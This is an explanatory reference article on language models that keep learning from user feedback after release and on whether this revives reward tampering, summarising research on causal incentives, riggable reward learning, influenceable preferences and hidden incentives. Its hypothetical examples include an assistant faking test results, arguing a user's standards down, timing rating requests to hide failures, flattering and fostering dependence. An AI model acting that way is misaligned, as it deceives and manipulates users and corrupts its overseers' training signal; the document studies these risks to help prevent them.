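# Learning from user feedback after release, and whether it brings back reward tampering

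## How can a language model go on learning from its users after release?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its developer normally trains it, releases it, and leaves it unchanged until a newer model replaces it. Some companies now also train on what happens after release, including the ratings users give, the suggestions they accept, and whether tasks succeed or fail. Other systems keep written notes from one conversation to the next. Both practices let a released system learn from its users, but they also raise an older concern in AI safety called reward tampering, in which a learning system influences the process that scores it instead of doing the work its designers wanted to reward.

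### Policies, rewards and updates

The concern comes from reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by letting it act and scoring the results. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the terms with the example of a thermostat that must learn to hold a room at 70°F. At each step, the thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose between the two based on the temperature. Its *reward* is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one series of steps from start to end, and an *update* is a change to the policy that makes well-rewarded choices more likely. The thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off at random, and over many episodes it learns to heat the room when it is cold.

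Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. The sum includes later rewards because an action affects both the immediate reward and the situations in which later rewards arrive. For example, running a heater now warms the room a few minutes later.

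### How a chat model is made

A chat model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to continue text from the web, but it needs further training to become an assistant. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model with only pretraining, the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a note on the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

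OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for that further training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and predicts how people would rate the answer with a single score. The difference between two answers' scores represents the odds that a person would prefer one to the other. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the chat model, called the policy, towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began.

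The reward in this scheme is a rough prediction of human judgement. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some contractors' rankings predicted other contractors' preferences with just under 70% accuracy. For tasks with checkable answers, developers can do without the prediction, because a program can reward the model when, for example, its solution to a mathematics problem is correct. According to Lambert, the leading models of 2026 are trained in many rounds that mix such methods.

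In this training, unlike the thermostat's, the model's answer has no influence on the next prompt, which comes from a dataset. Ouyang and colleagues call their setting a "bandit" environment, which presents a random customer prompt, takes one answer, returns a reward and ends the episode. As Lambert points out, this removes the chain of later situations from the problem, and the long sum shrinks to the expected score of one answer. Some developers instead model a conversation of several turns as a longer episode. The reward model stays the same while the chat model trains against it.

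After release, a model whose weights stay fixed receives no reward, so nothing it writes can raise or lower one. The company serves a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose the model tells a user that her weak business plan is brilliant, and she is delighted. Her delight doesn't change the weights, so the next person with a weak plan will get an answer drawn from the same distribution.

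InstructGPT's method let the researchers collect new rankings of the current model's answers, train a new reward model on them, and then train a new policy, as often as they liked. A model's answers could therefore affect a later reward model, though through rankings by hired contractors. In practice, most of the rankings covered answers from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

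### One thumbs-down, three designs

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a function that sorts customer records by date. The function crashes on records with no date, so she presses the thumbs-down button. What happens to that feedback depends on how the company has built its product.

In the oldest design, the company logs the prompt, the answer and the user's vote. The vote doesn't change the released model, which may give the same function to a thousand other people. According to Lambert, products differ in whether they use such data to train future models or only to compare models. If the data is used for training, it can help fit a new reward model, or it can train the new chat model directly, since some algorithms learn from single answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs. The new model, released months later, is then slightly less likely to forget about missing dates.

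A second design feeds the vote into an update within hours. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) cites the code-completion system Cursor Tab, where it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the reactions for the next update. The turnaround is short because the usual reinforcement-learning methods for language models need on-policy data, meaning reactions to the version that the update will change. After each update, the company has to collect fresh reactions from its users, since the earlier ones were to an older version. Under this design, the woman with the customer records and every other user may be using a model that her vote has altered before the end of the working day.

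The third design leaves the weights unchanged and stores lessons as written notes. In *Routed Continual Learning* (2026), for example, a language model reads the record of an agent's attempt at a task, works out why it went well or badly, and writes down lessons for similar tasks. For a success, its instructions allow at most three lessons, each with a title, a description of when to use it and one to three sentences of advice, and they forbid names or values specific to the task. A lesson from the failed function might advise checking for missing values before sorting. Consumer assistants use a simpler method, described in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*. Their memory features summarise past conversations into a profile of the user and insert it at the start of each new conversation. The model's answers change because its input has changed, so deleting the note restores the old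 behaviour.

### What users' reactions measure

The thumbs-down is the clearest of these signals, but users hardly ever give it. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese assistant, shared with users' consent, and found 65 explicit dislikes, or 0.16%. The same sessions contained 10,337 cases of users repeating a question and 4,773 of rephrasing one. A rating records an immediate reaction to one answer. Ratings miss the reactions of users who don't bother to click, and errors that users never notice.

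Follow-up messages are far more plentiful and carry more information, because people often write what went wrong. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations. Late in long conversations, more than half of the users' messages contained feedback on the previous answer. Most of it was negative, in the form of a rephrased request, a complaint, a correction or a call for more detail. Praise was rare, and some users gave it when the model failed to refuse an improper request, or to encourage it to go further. A model rewarded for earning praise would learn to comply in those cases. When the researchers trained a model on answers rewritten to meet users' complaints, it improved on a benchmark of short questions but not on one with longer and harder questions.

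The scheme in *Learning through Discernment* (2026) has a language model read the user's reaction and score the assistant's attempt at 100 for exactly right, 80 for acceptable, 20 for needing adjustment or 0 for wrong, with a blank where the reaction is unclear. A later version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict. It does not count sarcasm, silence, thanks for the effort rather than the result, or remarks from users who have settled for what they got. This rule keeps guesses out of the training data, but it also discards reactions from many disappointed users. *Feedback by Design* (2026) reports interviews in which users could tell that an answer was wrong but struggled to explain what was wrong with it. One stopped giving feedback once the assistant had got basic things wrong more than twice.

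Coding assistants can learn from whether the programmer accepts a suggestion, which requires no extra effort from the user. Acceptance shows that the code looked good enough at the time. A suggestion with a bug that surfaces a week later still counts as a success unless the system also tracks whether the edit survives, which takes longer. Survival is an imperfect measure too, because people undo good edits when they change their minds about what they want.

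Time spent with an assistant is easy to record but hard to interpret, because an hour may mean that the assistant is useful or that it keeps failing. Hong and colleagues treat a very quick reply to a long answer as a sign that the user only skimmed it, a rule they calibrated on cases where an explicit dislike followed. Sharing is just as ambiguous, since people share answers they admire as well as answers they want to complain about. Behdin and colleagues note that a system that keeps recommending certain content changes what its users prefer, so long-run engagement may rise because the users have changed, even if the service has not improved.

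When task success can be checked, it is the signal closest to what the user wanted. The check might be whether code passes its tests, a ride reaches its destination, or a refund goes through. Such checks don't measure everything that matters, and code can pass every test and still be very hard to maintain. Behdin and colleagues, who argue for learning after release, acknowledge that results may also arrive late or not at all. They give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which engineers can monitor with many instruments in a factory but which gets only sporadic feedback in a home.

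Language models have so far been unreliable at guessing how users felt, which limits their use in filling these gaps. Hong and colleagues tested 26 models on 2,000 interactions, half of them good and half bad according to users' feedback. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89% of the good ones and 62% of the bad; DeepSeek V3 recognised under 12% of the bad. A model that the researchers trained on real feedback recognised 72% of the bad ones. Liu and colleagues compared a chatbot's first answer with its second attempt after a complaint. A reward model that could read the complaint preferred the second attempt 58% of the time, but only 25% of the time without the complaint. Apparently, users often hadn't said what they wanted in the original request, so no judge could have worked it out from that alone. This gives companies a strong commercial reason to keep collecting reactions from real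 users, despite any risks.

### Levels of learning after release

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts released systems by what changes as they gain experience. It describes each system as having an internal state, which can include its weights, stored notes and the conversation so far. Inputs, outputs and feedback from the environment can change this state, so the system's answer to a question depends on both the question and the state.

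| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change |
| In-context | The conversation the model can read | Until the session ends |
| Storage-based | An external store of notes or files | Across sessions |
| Parameter-based | The system's own parameters, such as its weights | Across sessions |

A system can learn at more than one level. Nearly every chatbot learns within a session, so that a correction in the second message affects the third answer, and many now have a store as well. The woman's thumbs-down reaches the storage level if it becomes a note. The months-long route falls outside the scheme because Pacchiardi and colleagues cover systems that adapt continuously and on their own, not new versions that a company releases. The two-hour cycle is harder to classify, because each checkpoint is a new version from the provider, yet from the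 user's side the weights change with experience, much as at the parameter level. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe changes to the weights after release as a subject of research, but Behdin and colleagues point to a commercial product that already makes them several times a day.

For reward tampering, exactly what counts as learning after release matters less than whether the consequences of a model's actions feed back into training. A *live reward channel* exists when something scores the results of a released model's actions and training uses those scores to update that model or its successor. User feedback forms a slow channel if it trains next year's model and a fast one if it trains a checkpoint the same afternoon. It forms no channel if the company only reads it in a report. Notes that a model keeps in memory are an unclear case, because they can change its later behaviour without changing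 its weights or anyone computing a reward.

The classic arguments about reward tampering concerned an agent that keeps receiving reward while it acts in the world, so they seemed not to apply to a chat model that is fixed at release. If a model keeps receiving reward from its users after release, those arguments apply again, at least in part. How much of the problem returns depends on whether the model can score better by changing the users, their feedback or the scoring than by giving good answers, and on whether the model would ever discover this during training.

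## When does a learning agent gain by tampering with its reward?

The owner of Lambert's thermostat wants a comfortable room, but the thermostat's reward depends on a thermometer reading. Normally, the thermostat earns full reward when the room is comfortable. If it also controlled a small heater beside the thermometer, it could learn to earn full reward by warming the thermometer while the room stayed cold.

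*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021; first version 2019) analyses failures of this kind. It distinguishes the *intended reward*, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the *observed reward*, which the agent receives. A reward process produces the observed reward. This process includes a program that computes the reward, which the paper calls the *implemented reward function*, a way to give that program information about the world, and often a way for people to update the program.

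In their notation, the observed reward at time t is R(Sₜ; Θₜ) and the intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ\*), where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the function rewards. The thermostat's parameters would be its target temperature and the two-degree margin. Designers hope that Θₜ matches Θ\*, or will come to match it as they make corrections. This depends on conditions such as the agent not changing the program's code. An agent tampers with its reward function when it influences the function by violating one of these conditions.

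Some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, so a capable agent might use it to set its own score. An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might design an update that always gives it the maximum reward. This second case is *feedback tampering*, in which the agent influences how people train or update the reward function. An agent can also tamper with feedback by avoiding a correction.

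Input tampering changes the information the reward function receives, but not the function itself. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and it stops driving. Some changes to the input are harmless, such as when a robot turns its head and its camera records a different view. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only if it goes beyond the range the designers intended.

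An agent can also score well without interfering with the reward process. A thermostat that keeps an empty house at 70°F all winter collects full reward with an accurate thermometer and an unchanged target. This is gaming, which means exploiting a measure that was flawed from the start. Usage varies, and the paper itself at one point calls input tampering a kind of gaming. Here, *gaming* means only cases where the agent leaves the reward process alone, and *reward hacking* covers both gaming and tampering.

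### What a causal diagram can rule out

Researchers draw causal influence diagrams to find out when an agent would gain by tampering with its reward. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. An arrow into a circle or diamond shows a possible causal effect, and an arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that picks posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. They also affect clicks by changing the user's opinions, because a user with polarised opinions may click more predictably. The designers want the system to use only the direct effect. If the user saw the same post but held the opinions that another post would have given her, the expected number of clicks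 might change. If it would, the system has an incentive to control her opinions.

The paper on reward tampering calls such an incentive an instrumental goal, or a way to obtain reward. The agent must be able to cause some event that increases its observed reward. So influencing X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path, a chain of arrows all pointing the same way, from a decision to a reward. Affecting X earns nothing if no chain leads from X to a reward, and the agent can't affect X at all if no chain leads to it from the decision. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a later paper on intention in artificial agents, also relies on the fact that an agent can't affect X without a chain from its decision to X.

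If a variable X affects the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence X is to make it more informative. For example, when an assistant asks a clarifying question, such as which date format a user prefers, it changes what the user types next, but the reply raises the reward only by improving the assistant's next answer.

A path in the diagram doesn't prove that the agent has an incentive to tamper, because an arrow means only that one thing *can* depend on another, and in a particular system the dependence may be zero. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) proves a related result for problems with a single decision: if a path runs from X to the reward in a suitably simplified diagram, then some choice of probabilities and rewards would give the agent an incentive to intervene on X. People have to measure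 whether a real product has those probabilities and rewards. The absence of a path is much more informative, but only if the diagram includes every arrow that exists in the world.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues use a gridworld to illustrate reward tampering. A gridworld is a small board on which an agent moves from square to square. In this one, the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks.

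The implemented reward function has two parameters, one for the reward for each rock and one for each diamond. At the start they are the wrong way round, at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. When the agent passes over the square that represents the user, the user sets both parameters correctly, to −1 for rocks and +1 for diamonds. The board also has a square for each parameter, and stepping on it flips that parameter between +1 and −1. The designers assume that the agent will pass over the user's square and keep off the parameter squares, but nothing on the board forces it to do either.

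The table works out the rewards for a simple case with one rock and one diamond.

| What the agent does | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user and delivers the rock | +1 | −1 |
| Passes the user and delivers the diamond | +1 | +1 |
| Sets both parameters to +1 and delivers both | +2 | 0 |

An agent that maximises observed reward sets both parameters to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. In the diagram, the agent's action can affect the reward through the positions of the objects, which is the intended route, or through the parameters, which is tampering. The agent has no incentive to tamper if the reward function already gives maximum reward in every state.

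Nothing in the mathematics marks the parameter squares as special, and in another game they might be ordinary switches that the player is supposed to find. Everitt and colleagues point out that an act counts as tampering only relative to what the designers regard as the reward function and what they assumed about it. This causes little trouble on a board with labelled squares, but it is a much bigger problem with a chatbot, because its designers rarely have a complete list of the ways it may and may not influence a user.

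A second version of the board allows input tampering. The agent sees only four nearby squares, and its reward depends on the diamonds visible in its latest view of the goal area. Visiting certain squares adds fake diamonds to its view. The agent earns the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal.

Tampering with the camera makes it harder for the agent to navigate, because the agent relies on the same view that determines its reward. An agent that needs accurate information therefore has some reason to leave the camera alone. It loses that reason if the reward function has a separate view. Chat products are closer to this second case. The model reads the conversation, while the user judges the answer by what she knows and sees, so the model can mislead her without losing any information it uses.

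In 2021, Everitt and colleagues thought that most agents lacked the ability to tamper seriously with their reward. But they mentioned a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. They argued that if this is true, and if the algorithms are meant to serve useful content, then these algorithms already tamper with their reward.

According to the paper, reward tampering can arise when an agent acts in the same environment in which its reward is computed. The clearest case is online reinforcement learning, where an agent learns while deployed, and this is the case the paper models. Other systems gather data in one phase and learn from it in another. The paper says many of its results should hold for these systems in some form, but leaves the details to later work. Chat models trained on last year's ratings are systems of this kind. Cursor Tab also gathers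 data and learns in separate phases, but its cycle takes only about two hours, which makes it much closer to the online case.

### Learning a goal while pursuing it

The user's correction is always the same on the rocks-and-diamonds board, but an agent that learns its reward function by asking people can sometimes choose which correction it gets. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while maximising it. Its main example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor, depending on the advice of whichever parent the child asks. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1.

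Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking then teaches the child nothing, and choosing which parent to ask means choosing the reward function. A child who maximises reward asks the mother. Even if asking her loses the child 1 point whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because the remaining 9 points are more than the 1 point from asking the father.

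The researchers turned this into a gridworld with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. In one test, both parents would say "doctor", so the correct behaviour was to walk straight to the stethoscope for a reward of 0.9. The agent instead learned to avoid both parents and take the money. Until it asked, it treated each career as equally likely to be the right one, so it valued taking the money at 4.9, which is half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move. Asking would have committed it to medicine. Judged by the advice its parents would have given, it scored −0.1.

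Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's behaviour can change, on average, which reward function it learns. An *uninfluenceable* process meets a stronger standard, because the right reward function depends only on facts that the agent can discover by asking but can't change. They show why the average isn't enough with an example of an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides which side it plays, and it earns reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent now earns its reward by losing on purpose, which is far easier than winning.

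They also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is awkward for developers, who want to be able to correct a system's mistakes. A company that keeps retraining its reward model on new ratings is running such a process. An assistant could influence which users give ratings, or when they give them, which would be the equivalent of choosing a parent. For instance, it could invite a rating after an easy success and quickly change the subject after a failure. The reward model would then learn from honest ratings that overrepresent the assistant's successes.

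### When the person changes

Both papers assume there is a right answer about what the agent should do, even if the agent avoids learning it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's evaluation of an action depends on their cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change that state, so the same action can be bad by the person's earlier standards and good by their later ones.

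In their example, Bob's AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first, so the first exposure gives the system a reward of −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure gives +100. The total reward is −100 after one exposure, 0 after two and +100 after three. If Bob evaluates each step according to how he feels at the time, a system that plans at least three steps ahead gets the most reward by converting him.

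The original Bob would want the system never to show him such content, and the converted Bob would want it always to do so, so no policy is best by both standards. Carroll and colleagues point out that we can't settle mathematically which Bob is right, because the same numbers could describe a change that most people would welcome. People use tutors and therapists because they hope to change. The researchers define a system as having an incentive to influence someone's evaluations if every best policy changes how those evaluations develop, compared with a baseline in which the system does nothing. This definition doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones.

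The result also depends on when the person evaluates what happened. Recommender systems typically count clicks as they occur, which is close to asking Bob at every step. Carroll and colleagues liken standard training from human feedback to asking only at the end, because people judge an answer after they have read it. This favors influence even more, because the converted Bob approves of his own conversion and the system is rewarded for influencing him after a single step.

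A chat user is in the same position when she rates an answer, because the answer may already have changed her mind. The system gains from that change whatever its designers wanted, but whether to call it tampering depends on their goal. If they only wanted satisfied users, they may have no reason to object.

### What tampering means when users give ratings

If her rating is the reward, the woman who wanted a function to sort her customer records is part of the reward process, along with the button and the software that records her vote. Even the intended way to earn a thumbs-up depends on her, because she has to notice that the function works. The designers can't remove that dependence without removing the reason for collecting ratings. Her assistant could earn a thumbs-up in at least four ways.

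| The assistant's answer | Why she approves | What to call it |
|---|---|---|
| A function that handles missing dates | It works | Intended behaviour |
| Tidy code that crashes on records she is unlikely to try | Her quick check misses the fault | Gaming |
| A faulty function with a false report of successful tests | She has been misinformed | Input tampering |
| A faulty function and a persuasive argument that missing dates are her problem | Her standards have changed | Reward-function tampering |

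The boundaries between these cases are not sharp. Tidy comments on faulty code also encourage a false belief, and an argument about missing dates might be good advice. The assistant doesn't need to understand any of this or intend to deceive her, because training can reinforce an answer simply for getting good feedback.

If the company uses ratings to train a reward model, the reward model becomes the implemented reward function, and the user's vote is part of the data that sets its parameters. Misleading her and lowering her standards are then both feedback tampering. One vote makes very little difference, and the benefit goes to a chat model trained later.

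A model can also influence this data without gaining reward from it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built models whose better answers also contained an unrelated bias, such as a tendency to mention "AI". They found that training on preferences for the better answers strengthened the bias too. They distinguish this from reward tampering because the influence promotes the bias rather than increasing the reward, and they leave open whether it occurs in ordinary training.

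### Five conditions

None of these papers provides a checklist for released chat models. The following list is this reference's own summary of what has to be true for tampering to pay:

1. *Shared setting.* The model acts where its reward is computed.
2. *Influence.* Its actions can change the feedback.
3. *Return.* The feedback updates the policy that acted, or its successor.
4. *Span.* Training credits the action with the later reward it brings.
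5. *Discovery.* Training can find the strategy by trial, or the model can reason its way to it.

The idea of a shared setting comes from the remark about online learning, and the idea of influence comes from the test with directed paths. InstructGPT's chat model had no influence over its reward model during reinforcement learning, because the reward model stayed the same. The chat model could still learn to exploit mistakes in the scores.

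A released model with fixed weights gets no return from influencing people, however many it influences. Training a successor on the model's ratings restores that return, but the link is weaker than in the gridworld, where the agent that changes the reward parameters also collects the reward. With a successor, the tampering strategy persists only if the new model learns it too.

Bob's case shows why span matters. If training scored each exposure on its own, by how he felt when it began, the first exposure would count as a loss of 100, and the system would learn to avoid it. With a longer span, that kind of influence increases reward, although other kinds can reduce it because their later losses also count. Some tampering needs hardly any span. The argument about missing dates earns its reward with the woman's next click. Flattery can even spread between versions this way. Users reward it today,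 a reward model learns to score it highly, and next year's chat model learns to flatter. But a system would learn to make users easier to please next year only if training connected today's answers with next year's ratings, which scoring answers one at a time does not do.

The more complicated a tampering strategy is, the less likely an agent is to discover it by chance. Suppose a scheme takes ten specific steps, and a model takes each of them one time in ten. The whole scheme will occur about once in ten billion attempts, and training can't reinforce something that never happens. Models often start an answer with a compliment, so training has many chances to reinforce that. A model that can plan might find the longer scheme without relying on chance. Everitt and colleagues don't specify how capable an agent has to be, and they suggest that agents may become competent at tampering before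 they understand it.

Even if all five conditions hold, tampering may not be worth it. The model could put the effort of influencing someone into a better answer instead, which may get more reward. If any condition fails, the model has nothing to gain from tampering, but it may still flatter users because its earlier training taught it to.

Gaming a flawed measure requires fewer of these conditions. Training has to reward the flawed measure, and the model has to find the flaw, but the model doesn't need to influence the people or programs that judge it. This makes it hard to classify sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. If raters already preferred to hear that they were right, a model that tells them so is gaming their preference. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training instead teaches the model to influence raters by flattering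 them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Both explanations predict the same flattering answers and high ratings, so to tell them apart, researchers would need to know how the raters would have judged the work without the flattery.

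## Does live training reward influence over users, and would a model come to seek reward?

Scoring each reply separately seems to remove a model's incentive to make users easier to please later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this protection in simple learning systems and found that it mostly held until they added a second, slower process that selected among the learners.

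### Incentives that a learner never finds

Their main example is a system that recommends content and is judged by its operator on how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can improve its accuracy by learning more about its audience or by changing that audience, for instance by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for any change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. Some of these changes are welcome. For example, when a device warns drivers of a collision, they brake and the predicted collision doesn't happen.

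An incentive is *present* if a behaviour would improve the measured performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. For a recommender measured on how well it predicts its users, the incentive to drive away unpredictable users is present whenever some kinds of user are easier to predict than others. The incentive stays hidden if training ignores how the recommender's choices change the audience. Even a recommender that could learn the behaviour may not pursue the incentive, because it may be too hard to work out which articles drive people away, or because making better predictions improves measured performance more.

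Causal diagrams help show whether an incentive is present. Whether a model learns to act on it also depends on the training algorithm, so designers can discourage a whole class of strategies, without listing them, by choosing an algorithm that hides the incentive. Hiding the incentive doesn't forbid the behaviour, so a recommender with no incentive to change its users may still change them by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this approach to rewarding a system for keeping people's preferences fixed, because people should be able to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

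### Two small tests

When a learner in a real product doesn't pursue an incentive, it is hard to tell whether the incentive was hidden from the learner or whether the cause was limited capacity, too little training or bad luck. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

In the prediction test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and training reduces its squared error. The best prediction in any single round is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no randomness in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first number's variance from the error in the next round, so it lowers the total error over the two rounds if that variance is more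 than 0.25. A learner passes if it predicts zero anyway.

The other test is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this test, a single agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | +½ | 0 |

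Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a whole point in the next round, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −½. But the researchers used myopic training, which credits an action only with its immediate reward, and under which defecting is always better. An agent passes this test by defecting, because cooperation represents any sacrifice of present reward that changes the world so as to raise later reward.

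With ordinary myopic training, the learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it measures each one's performance, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. This is an *outer loop*, a slower selection process around the training of each learner. The learners now often failed, even though the performance measure and the myopic training inside the loop hadn't changed.

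Failures were more common in larger populations, which are more likely to include an unusually cooperative agent. They were also more common with shorter intervals, because the outer loop then selects more often. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and plotted the average level of cooperation for each instead of giving one failure rate.

One of the two explanations they suggest is that the outer loop can reward effects that take longer to appear. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over each interval, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step.

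Population-based training, however, led to cooperation even when it compared agents after every step. The other explanation is that an agent's latest reward partly reflects its own past behaviour. An agent that has been cooperating for a while earns 0 and one that has been defecting earns −½, so comparing only their latest rewards still favours the cooperator.

The same confusion appeared in an agent with no outer loop. The agent used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. Because it usually repeated its previous move, it mostly saw cooperation earn 0 and defection earn −½, which made cooperation look better than it was. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time. This happened only with an artificial start, in which the agent had one invented memory of a bad result from defecting and the first round treated it as having just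 cooperated. Without that start, it always learned to defect. The 10 failures show that myopic training can go wrong in this way, but not how often it would.

### Rotating learners, and a simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates learners through several copies of the environment. When a learner cooperates and then moves on, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. Selection no longer favours cooperation because the sacrifice helps a competitor.

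Rotation brought failures in both tests down to nearly the level of ordinary training, and none of the Q-learning agents ended up mostly cooperating. Rotation worked less well with just ten learners and selection after every step. In that setup, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The researchers then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Users of that type then become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them, and their interest in its topic grows. Users therefore change in this simulation anyway, and the researchers tested whether an outer loop would increase that change. They ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without an outer loop that replaced the least accurate recommenders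 with copies of the most accurate every ten steps.

With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but their users' interests and the mix of users changed faster and further. The audience typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Greater accuracy alone might explain the extra change, so the researchers also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those trained with the outer loop had changed their users more than the others when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was lower, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive.

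Rotation didn't work in this simulation. It mainly slowed learning when there was no outer loop, and with the loop it made no significant difference to how fast or how far the users changed. Krueger and colleagues think rotation was unsuitable because the copies of the audience become different from one another, so a good recommendation for one may be bad for the next. Real groups of users differ too, so it is doubtful that rotation would work in a product.

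We can't use the simulation to estimate how large these effects would be outside it. Krueger and colleagues call it extremely crude, and their results depended on starting with an even mix of users and on the mix changing faster than individual interests. Their more general finding does carry over, which is that developers can expose an incentive by changing how they select among learners, even if they leave the performance measure alone.

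### A small loss now, ten small gains later

A made-up example shows why the span of training matters so much. An assistant corrects a user's letter at her request, then adds that she has a poor ear for tone and should check every letter with the assistant before sending it. This slightly annoys her and lowers her expected rating by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But she comes to rely on the assistant, and each of her next ten ratings rises by 0.02.

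| Later ratings credited to the reply | Total change in reward |
|---|---|
| None | −0.05 |
| The next two | −0.05 + 0.04 = −0.01 |
| The next three | −0.05 + 0.06 = +0.01 |
| All ten | −0.05 + 0.20 = +0.15 |

Training on the whole relationship selects for the remark, even though training on each turn separately selects against it. Training starts to favor the remark once the credit covers three later ratings. If later rewards are discounted so that each rating counts for 90% as much as the one before, the total is still about +0.07. It stays positive until the 90% is lowered to about 72%.

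As in Bob's case, the same numbers could result from a good influence, such as a lesson in judging tone that the user found tedious but useful. Training on single turns would select against that lesson too. A company that wants its assistant to teach people therefore has a legitimate reason to train over a longer span, but doing so would also reward the assistant for making them dependent.

A company might also lengthen the span without meaning to. If it rewards every reply in a conversation when the user returns the following week, a reply that makes her more dependent can earn credit for the return visit. The conversation's score then includes a later effect, even though the conversation may look like a separate training example.

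### One person's weights or a million people's

The number of people who share a model also matters. Suppose a company trains one model on a million users with equal weight. Suppose also that the remark about tone works only on this user, because she is unusually unsure of her writing. Her gain of 0.15 raises the average by only 0.00000015, which is far too little to have a noticeable effect on training. If the remark has the same effect on everyone, the average rises by the full 0.15. Pooling users therefore makes it hard for a model to learn tricks that work on only one person, but it doesn't prevent the model from learning tricks that work on most people.

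The company could instead tune a separate set of weights to each user. Each model's feedback would then all come from one user, so changing her standards would change nearly everything the model gets rewarded for. In a model trained on all users' pooled feedback, changing one person's standards has almost no effect on future reward, so the incentive to do it is very weak.

But one person supplies very little data. If her ratings vary from reply to reply with a standard deviation of 0.5, it would take about 90 ratings with the remark and 90 without it for a difference of 0.15 to reach twice its standard error, a common rough test for telling a real effect from noise. Users rarely press the thumbs-down button, so a personal model that relied on it might never collect enough ratings, and would do better with users' follow-up messages.

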